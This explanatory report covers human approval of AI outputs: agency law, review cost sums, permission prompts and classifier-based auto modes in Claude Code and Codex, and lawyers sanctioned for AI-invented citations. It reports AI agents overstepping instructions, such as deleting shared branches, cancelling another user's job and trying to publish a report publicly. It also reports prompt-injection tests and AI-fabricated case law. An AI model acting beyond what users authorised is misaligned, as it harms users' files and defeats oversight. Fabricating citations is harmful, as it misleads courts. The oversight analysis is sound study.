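# Human approval of AI outputs before they take effect: control, rules and responsibility

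## What it means for a person to approve an AI output

Banks, hospitals, law firms and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to score applicants, read scans, draft documents and propose targets. Each must decide whether a person reviews the model's output before it takes effect. Some let the output take effect at once, others hold it until somebody approves it, and there are many arrangements in between. Lawmakers have begun to regulate this choice. The EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems, and a California bill would require human approval before an AI system acts on critical infrastructure. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin cites both in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* and objects that such laws require an overseer without ensuring that this person is able to oversee the system.

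In this report, an output is anything a model produces, such as a score, a text, a recommendation, a command or a request to act. Its effect is the change in the world that follows from it, such as a refused claim or a deleted file. A review point is a stage, before or after the effect, where a person can examine the output and stop or reverse its effect.

### One loan refusal, five places to step in

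Suppose a bank uses a model to score applications for small loans, based on each applicant's payslips and credit history. One applicant's score falls below the bank's cut-off, so the software generates a refusal letter and posts it. The letter is the output, and its effect begins when the applicant reads it, gives up on the car she needed for work, or borrows elsewhere at a worse rate.

Standing approval is a decision in advance that a whole class of outputs may take effect without individual review. For example, a bank's credit committee might test a model on old cases, pick a cut-off score, and decide that refusals below it can be sent without anyone reading them. The committee may know the model's error rate quite well, but when it gives this approval it knows nothing about the individual applicants.

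Approval, in the ordinary sense, is a person's decision to let a particular output take effect. For example, a loan officer opens each AI-generated draft and either releases it or holds it back. Whether the officer learns anything about the applicant depends on what the screen shows and how many drafts are waiting.

In a looser arrangement, the letters wait in a queue for an hour and then go out automatically, while an officer watches the queue and can remove any of them. The officer may have the same screen and training as under the stricter arrangement, but inaction now lets letters through instead of stopping them, so if the officer goes to lunch, they all go out.

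After the bank sends the letters, an auditor can check a sample of them. This changes nothing for most applicants, but the bank can reopen the sampled cases, and the committee may move the cut-off or withdraw its standing approval if the sample shows too many errors. Sampling can easily miss rare errors. If one refusal in 1,000 is wrong, even an auditor who recognises every mistake has to read about 3,000 refusals to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong one.

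Last, the applicant can appeal. A person then reviews her case with her account of what the model got wrong, which nobody had earlier. But she will appeal only if she knows she is allowed to, suspects an error and has the time to pursue it.

A bank can combine these. It might have standing approval for the clearest refusals, an officer for the borderline ones, and appeals for everybody.

### In, on and out of the loop

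Most public discussion uses the phrase "human in the loop" or one of its variants. In a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into closed loops with no human in them and systems "containing a human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase from there into American military policy, where it acquired variants. Human Rights Watch defined the three main ones for weapons in 2012. A robot has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The human is on the loop if an operator oversees the robot and "can override the robots' actions". The human is out of the loop if the robot selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction". The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* adds "after the loop", for review once the operation is over.

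Applied to the loan letters, the phrases fall out roughly as follows.

| Review point | What happens if the person does nothing | Usual phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Standing approval of a class | The model stays out of use; once the committee has approved the class, every letter goes | Out of the loop, though some would say in |
| Approval of each output | The letter stays in draft | In the loop |
| Watching with power to stop | The letter goes | On the loop |
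| Sampling afterwards | The letter has gone, and the refusal stands | Out of the loop, or after the loop |
| Appeal | The letter has gone, and the refusal stands | Out of the loop, or after the loop |

The hedge in the first row is one reason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using the terms. Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. His civilian example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop. If it is only managing speed and distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop. The same problem arises with the Air Force's planned uncrewed "wingman" aircraft, since a pilot would give orders and the aircraft would carry them out. Anders Fogh Rasmussen,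 a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. By that definition, the bank's credit committee is also out of the loop, although it could truthfully say that people approve the bank's lending decisions.

DiNapoli's other objections matter more for judging a review. The phrases set no minimum quality for the review, so an officer who releases 300 letters an hour unread is as much "in the loop" as one who checks every payslip. They also draw attention away from people's earlier choices, such as the cut-off, and encourage policymakers to add a human at the end and treat the problem as solved. He would have the department ask for meaningful human control, which it could establish in various ways and at different stages of a system's development and use. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, also examined the history of the terms for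 built-in ethical assumptions and proposed a new scale of human involvement.

A weakness of being "on the loop" is that the person may have too little time to intervene. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* points out that events will often move too fast for a suitable intervention, and that network lag and human reaction time make this worse when the person is watching remotely. Kolt (2026) similarly worries that monitoring, a standard remedy when one person acts for another, may not be effective against AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that work at great speed and scale. In the bank, the officer can carry out a review only because of the hour in the queue. If that hour were cut to a second, the officer would still have a stop button but no time to use it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) stresses that such failures are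 often outside the human's control and warns against making scapegoats of the people placed in these positions.

The phrases are hard to avoid because they are so common. They give a rough idea of where a person fits in the process, but they don't specify what that person could see, how long they had, or what would have happened without them.

### What the approver knew

Agency law already addresses when one person's act counts as another's. US courts rely heavily on the standard reference, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which is a private codification of judge-made law. It covers relationships in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A model is not a person in this sense, so the rules apply to AI outputs partly by analogy. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that technical ideas of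 an agent match only some of the legal ones, and that computer scientists have neglected the agent's loyalty and the position of third parties.

Standing approval closely resembles the legal concept of actual authority. An agent has actual authority when the principal's communications lead the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants the agent to act in this way. The principal does not need to approve each deal, but the authority has limits. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), an assistant who is given five dollars to fetch a coffee probably has no authority to order a $12,000 espresso machine on the employer's account.

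The casebook also reprints a harder case, *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in 2009. For years a son had signed medical papers for his elderly mother, with her agreement. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers without discussing them with her, including an optional agreement to take all disputes to arbitration. The court held that his authority covered the papers she needed for admission but not the arbitration agreement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests in *Agentic AI Part II* that an AI agent may gain implied authority in a similar way, when a user repeatedly lets it perform a category of task without intervening. As in *Koricic*, someone still has to decide where that category ends. Authority can also lapse when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. For example,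 a bank that approved its loan model before a recession might ask whether the approval still holds.

Ratification works in the other direction. Section 4.01 of the Restatement defines it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", with the result that the act counts as if the agent had possessed authority all along. The agent has already acted, without authority, and the principal adopts the act. Several conditions apply:

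- Ratification generally takes effect retroactively, but it does not always let the agent off. If an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim in the bankruptcy without forgiving the agent (§ 4.02).
- The actor must have been an agent or have purported to be one (§ 4.03). The American Law Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, reported a case that failed on this ground: companies could not ratify an unlawful text message from a marketing firm that had never been, or claimed to be, their agent.
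- The principal must have legal capacity when ratifying (§ 4.04).
- Ratification must come before events that would make it unfair to third parties, for instance before the other side has withdrawn from the deal (§ 4.05).
- The principal must know the material facts, or choose to go ahead without knowing them (§ 4.06).

The condition about knowledge is the important one here. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, ranks ratification among the more demanding kinds of consent in agency law. Authority given in advance may be quite general, but ratification has to concern specific conduct, so an open-ended expression of assent is not enough. She gives the example of a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued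 that he had thereby ratified the settlement. A Colorado appeals court would not treat the payment as clear ratification without a further look at the facts, since nothing the client had signed indicated that taking it would ratify the settlement.

The judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) disagreed about how much knowledge is enough. USA Funds owned Shyriaa Henderson's defaulted student loans. It had hired a servicing company, Navient, which hired debt collectors, and Henderson said that the collectors had repeatedly autodialled a number she never gave them. USA Funds had no contract with the collectors, but it audited them, and in 2000, 2009 and 2010 it noted improper practices and recommended corrective action. The same collectors stayed on, and USA Funds kept receiving loan payments.

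Two of the three judges held that a reasonable jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the unlawful calls, either because it actually knew about them or because it showed "willful ignorance". The second would mean that it knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, did not investigate, and kept the benefits. Judge Bybee dissented. He read the record as showing that USA Funds had reported problems whenever it found them and asked Navient to correct them, and he argued that calling this ratification imposed strict liability, that is, liability without fault. His worry has force, because a company has a reason to audit a contractor less if finding faults is enough to make it answerable for them. The majority would presumably reply that USA Funds could have acted on what its audits found.

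The Ninth Circuit, which decided *Henderson*, recommends stricter wording to trial judges than the majority used in that case. Its model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*, revised in March 2025, requires the principal to have made a "conscious and affirmative decision" with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events", a standard that silence or indifference would be unlikely to meet.

A loan officer who releases a draft letter does not ratify it in the legal sense, because the letter has not yet been sent. A bank that discovers a batch of unauthorised refusals and lets them stand comes closer to ratification. But the test of what the approver knew is useful for any approval. Suppose three officers each release the same wrong refusal. The first read the payslips and misjudged them. The second saw only the score, knew that the payslips were missing from the screen, and clicked anyway.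 The third saw a summary that looked complete and had no reason to suspect that it left out half the applicant's income. All three clicks look identical in the bank's log. The first officer made the decision, and the second chose to proceed in ignorance. It is hard to say that the third adopted the refusal in any serious sense, and in that case it is more useful to ask who designed the summary.

None of this frees the bank from liability. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not it knew of them. Asking what the approver knew helps us judge what an approval was worth, but it does not change other grounds of liability.

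### When a review pays

Finding out the facts takes time, so somebody has to decide how much checking is worth doing.

Let p be the share of outputs that are bad, and L the loss when a bad one takes effect. The catch rate d is the share of bad outputs that the review stops. On average, then, reviewing an output saves p·d·L. Against this stands the cost of the review, c, which the bank pays every time. Reviewers also stop some good outputs by mistake. If f is the false-block rate, the share of good outputs that the review wrongly stops, and B is the loss from each wrong block, these mistakes cost (1 − p)·f·B on average. Review pays when

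p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad, that a bad output costs $10,000, that a review costs $1, and that reviewers never block a good output. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per output. A review with a catch rate of 0.9 prevents $9 of that loss. A review with a catch rate of 0.1 prevents only $1, so it breaks even, and one with a lower catch rate loses money. The first two reviews might look the same to an observer because they could use the same staff, screen and button.

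Wrongly blocking even a small share of good outputs can change the result, because nearly all outputs are good. If reviewers wrongly stop one good output in 100 and each wrong block causes only $100 of rework, this adds about $1 per output. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even catch rate doubles to 0.2. In the loan case, however, wrongly stopping a refusal may mean lending to somebody who cannot repay. If that costs the bank $2,000, wrong blocks at the same rate add about $20 per output, and even a reviewer who caught every bad refusal would do more harm than good.

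American courts often apply a rougher version of this sum in negligence cases. Under the Learned Hand formula, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. The basic formula has no term for whether the precaution works. Htin shows why this omission matters for human review. If a hospital buys a model because it finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot verify the output by eye, and the burden of doing it properly "approaches infinity". In the terms used above, d stays close to zero at any c that the hospital could afford.

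The catch rate, d, is also the number organisations are least likely to know. They can calculate c from payroll records, but to measure d they would have to plant known errors among the outputs, or carefully recheck a sample, and count how many errors the reviewers had stopped. The same person's d can vary. It tends to rise with the time allowed for each case, which raises c as well, and it may fall when errors are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, give reason to doubt any high catch rate that nobody has measured.

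Reversibility is one of two features that change this calculation a good deal. If the bank can undo a wrong refusal within a week, and the week costs the applicant $300, then L is $300 and the expected loss is 30 cents per output. A $1 review beforehand would then cost more than it could save, and a decent appeal process may do better. This holds only if somebody notices the error in time, and some effects, such as a death or the deletion of a file with no backup, cannot be undone.

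The other is delay, because holding outputs for review makes the good ones wait along with the bad. The cost of waiting therefore belongs in c. If a letter waits a day and that costs $12, then c is $13, more than the $10 that a perfect reviewer could save. Delay can also make a review worthless. An officer who reaches the letter after the applicant has signed with another lender may correct the file, but L has already happened.

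### Who picks the point, and who pays for it

The calculation so far counts all losses equally, whoever bears them, but in practice the bank pays c and the applicant bears most of L. Suppose the bank bears only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss, through complaints and lost business. A review with a catch rate of 0.9 then saves the bank an average of 90 cents and costs it $1. The bank will sensibly drop the review, even though it saves the bank and its applicants $9 between them for each $1 spent.

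Choosing a review point is therefore a question of control, governance and ethics as well as engineering. The choice determines how many bad outputs get through. A bank left to itself will use its own figure for L, but a regulator or court may insist on a different one. A legal rule does not settle the matter by itself, because a rule that requires only a person's presence makes the bank pay c but leaves it free to let d fall. The choice also distributes losses among people who had no part in making it.

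If the bank moves review from the loan officer to the appeals desk, it reviews only the refusals that applicants appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, 10 are wrong. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, and the appeals desk never makes a mistake, the bank corrects one refusal and leaves nine. Its overall catch rate is 0.1, the same as that of the officer whose reviews only broke even, but it saves a lot of money by paying for a handful of reviews instead of 10,000. The nine applicants who did not appeal lose $10,000 each, and most of them will never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

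## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that does software work on a developer's computer. When the developer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and may send the result to a repository that colleagues share. It does much of this through shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the operating system to do things such as start a program or delete a folder. Each proposed command is an output that takes effect when the computer runs it. A bad edit is usually easy to undo, but a deleted production database may be impossible to recover.

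Coding agents are a useful first case because Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, has measured d, the catch rate that most organisations do not know. It planted dangerous commands among ordinary ones and counted how many people stopped them.

### Asking every time

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. A command did not run until the developer answered. The developer could allow or refuse it, and could also tell the program not to ask again about similar commands.

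A developer who works this way may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Users accepted 93 per cent of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The rates alone cannot establish this, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Software does not get tired, yet OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1 per cent of requests, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

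The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off altogether.

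*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, which the command doesn't show.

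*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. This complicates Frankfurt Kurnit's suggestion about implied authority, because someone who has approved a hundred prompts may not have read any of them.

### Handing the prompts to a classifier

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview. On August 14 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and scheduled the same change for late October in most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

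In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, takes over most approvals. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder generally need no approval, because the developer can inspect and undo edits later. The classifier checks most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder before they take effect. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want a persuasive explanation to influence its decision.

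By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, releases to a live system, running code straight from the internet, and force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared repository. It also blocks attempts to disable logging or grant new access rights. Some of the rules come from incidents at Anthropic. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

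Both concern what the user has authorised as much as how dangerous the action is. For many of its rules, the classifier allows a risky action if the user asked for exactly that action. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to clean up a repository does not authorise a force push, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does.

In auto mode, the classifier is never supposed to approve one built-in category of action, data exfiltration (such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination), even if the user has authorized it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

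When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval, though most sessions will never reach either limit.

### What 1,053 testers caught

To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

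The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands both stopped, each stopped alone, and neither stopped.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
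| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that keeping a person as a second check on the classifier would have achieved very little. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people as well. Even 89.6 per cent may be too high, because a person who knows that a classifier has already cleared a command may look at it less carefully.

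The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that extra prompts can be harmful, because each one uses up attention that the reviewer will need for a later, more dangerous one. This result comes from modelling rather than from observing people, but the testers' decline is the kind the model assumes.

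### What each review is worth

The cost formula from the loan example applies directly to these catch rates. The table uses the same figures as before (one bad output in 1,000, a $10,000 loss, $1 per human review) and leaves out wrong blocks for now.

| Review | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented per command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | about 17% | $1.70 |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | $1.36 |
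| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $0.50 |
| Classifier | 89.0% | $8.90 |
| Classifier, then tester | 89.6% | $8.96 |

The average human review, used alone, saves about as much as it costs, but late in a session it saves less than it costs. When human review follows the classifier, it costs $1 and saves another 6 cents.

A dollar may be too high an estimate for a glance at a prompt. If the developer earns $100 an hour and takes five seconds, the review costs 14 cents. At that price, asking a person is well worth the money when there is no classifier, but still not as a second check on top of one. The estimate also omits the largest cost, keeping the developer at the keyboard and the agent waiting.

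Wrong blocks could change the comparison. Anthropic published no false-block rate for either side from the tester study, but its engineers had measured the classifier's in March. On a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At $100 per wrong block, this would add 40 cents per command and still leave the classifier far ahead. In practice, a wrong block often means only a retry, since the agent can look for another route.

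Even so, a rate of 0.4 per cent produces many false alarms when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 were bad, the classifier would correctly block about 89 of every 100,000 commands and wrongly block about 400, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. If every block went to a person, most of the remaining prompts would be false alarms, and the person might soon learn to approve those without checking too.

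Anthropic's classifier runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The quick check alone missed 6.6 per cent of a set of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. With both checks, the false-block rate fell to 0.4 per cent, but the miss rate rose to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid interrupting people. That may be a reasonable trade, but Anthropic made it as the seller, and it puts users' files at risk.

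### How far to trust the numbers

An obvious weakness of the tester study is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who knows which database holds the customers' records, and who will have to explain its disappearance, has more reason to read the prompt and a better chance of understanding it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistake often looks like a sensible next step. Careful reviewers on their own systems might do several times better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier.

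The classifier's 89 per cent may not carry over to real work either. The 17 per cent miss rate from March is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar result from the AmPermBench benchmark, on which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

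Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

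This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage, however good the reviewing is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

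Anthropic designed, paid for and published all this research, and sells the product that benefits. Agents that run longer without stopping are more useful to its customers and probably increase its revenue. Two outside firms did some of the testing. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, wrote synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. None of this testing measures human review, so an independent repeat of the tester study on developers' own projects would be more useful than further tests of the classifier. I still expect a repeat to find the gap, because it is so large and because the users who switched their prompts off had evidently stopped finding them useful.

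Anthropic compares auto mode with what a typical user does, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Reviewing the plan

Besides asking permission for individual actions, Claude Code can research a task and present a written plan before it edits any source files. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

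Developers may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once, neither of which is dangerous, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does. But the difference in rejection rates does show that the same people are willing to read and object when they can answer the question. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the information in different approval screens and finds that plans and before-and-after views of file edits give the reviewer the most. Most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least. Developers also see a plan just once, while they are still thinking about the task.

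This is a good reason to move human review to the start of the work. The developer knows better than any classifier what the task is for and which parts of the system to leave alone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, likewise suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin. It also recommends letting low-risk actions proceed and making mistakes reversible, so the developer does not have to catch every problem in advance.

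But plan review cannot replace a check on actions, because the agent may run into something the plan does not cover. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. The plan would presumably have listed only the upload, and a careful reader would have approved it.

Some developers also review anything that would reach other people before it goes out. A file edit is easy to reverse, but a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the comments Claude drafts on colleagues' code himself before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health told Vorwerck that he set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

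### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but by default has no network access. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the new mode "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes the reviewer but not the limits of the sandbox.

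In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. In separate tests on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent. The figure for Claude Code's classifier was 89 per cent, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures are not directly comparable.

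The systems differ in what the reviewing model receives. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier commands, while Anthropic withholds both from its classifier. OpenAI's system also interrupts the agent sooner when denials accumulate, after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

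Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference probably comes from the underlying models, since an average of only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer. Auto-review still reduced the success rate against OpenAI's model from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

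### Who answers for the classifier's approval

When developers approved each command themselves, it was at least clear who had given approval. In auto mode, the classifier approves commands under rules that Anthropic wrote and in a mode that Anthropic selected.

The contracts put most of the responsibility on the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to Claude Code on the Pro and Max plans, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the service does on the user's behalf. Users accept the risk of using the service and agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims arising from the use of those actions. Anthropic limits its own total liability to the greater of $100 and the last six months' fees, as far as the law allows.

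For businesses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", and make it responsible for all activity under its account. They generally cap liability at the previous twelve months' fees. For preview services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 if those fees were higher. The lower cap probably applied to companies that tried auto mode in its first months. An agent that wipes a production database could easily cost a company far more than any of these amounts.

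Under Anthropic's consumer terms, which took effect in October 2025, before auto mode existed, users should not rely on actions without independently confirming their accuracy. The permission prompt was the most obvious place to do this. Anthropic has since removed the prompt by default because evidence showed that people hardly used it to check actions, but users' contractual responsibility has not changed. They can still return to manual approval with a keystroke or require a prompt for particular commands. This arrangement is fair to users who understand that choice, but harder to defend for those who have seen only one notice at the start of a session and never learned what the classifier allows.

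In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, the consultant and blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) describes this change from the user's side. He recalls that when he switched the mode on himself in June, he knew what it did and accepted that any mistake "was on me". He points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. In the terms of agency law, Vonk gave a standing approval in June, while a new user in September mostly failed to withdraw one that Anthropic had drafted.

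A developer's employer may have made the choice for them. Garner Health, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. The employer gave the standing approval in that case, so it would be unfair to treat a developer who followed the company's settings as having personally approved each command. Kunsman takes a stricter view of his own position at Gusto: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

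In a survey of terms of service, Loyal Agents found that OpenAI's consumer terms also leave the risk of using outputs with the user, and that its business agreement expressly denies an agency relationship. These terms bind only the company and its customer, so a third party whose files a coding agent deletes can still bring a negligence claim against whoever failed to take reasonable care.

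## Court filings signed without checking the citations

When lawyers use AI to research or draft a court filing, the output takes effect once one of them signs the filing and sends it to the court. That lawyer is responsible for having checked it, whereas a developer who approves a coding agent's command certifies nothing. The best-known failure is the hallucinated citation, in which a model produces the name, reference number and summary of a court decision that never existed.

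### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer on the case to sign every pleading, motion and other paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the signer certifies, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that the filing has no improper purpose and that its legal contentions have proper support. That support can come from existing law or from what IP Glossary calls a "non-frivolous argument" for changing the law. The signer also vouches for the factual claims and denials.

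A lawyer who signs a filing therefore vouches for the inquiry behind it as well as its contents. In *Business Guides*, which Justia summarises, the US Supreme Court read an earlier version of the rule to mean that anyone who signs without making a reasonable inquiry is liable to sanctions. On that reading, a lawyer who signs an unread brief is at fault even if every citation is correct. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, finds that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

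English lawyers owe a similar duty under their professional codes. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, or draft a contention they do not consider properly arguable. Solicitors have similar duties and remain accountable for work others do for them. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court applied these duties to AI, saying that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments.

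*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York, made the problem famous. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fake citations instead of correcting them.

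### Five missing cases in a housing claim

*Ayinde* shows how such citations can get past several people. Mr Ayinde had asked Haringey council in London to review its decision that he had no priority need for housing, and he challenged its failure to house him in the meantime. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, supervised the paralegal Sunnelah Hussain on the case. The centre instructed Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, who drafted and signed the grounds of claim.

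Forey cited five decisions that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had a genuine reference number, but it belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to house someone during a review, when the Act only says that it may. The law centre relied on specialist barristers and did not routinely check their citations. Forey said nobody at her chambers checked her written work either, though her chambers disputed her account of its supervision.

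On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor told the law centre that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later he told it that they did not exist. Hussain repeatedly asked Forey for copies but never received any. On 5 March the centre sent the council a reply drafted by Forey that referred to "cosmetic errors". Amadigwe had changed only "I" and "me" to "we". He thus adopted her explanation as the centre's own without finding out whether the cases existed, although the council had told him in writing that they did not.

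In April, Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Two senior judges then heard the matter and concluded that Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which can carry up to two years in prison. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because such proceedings could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators and found Hussain blameless.

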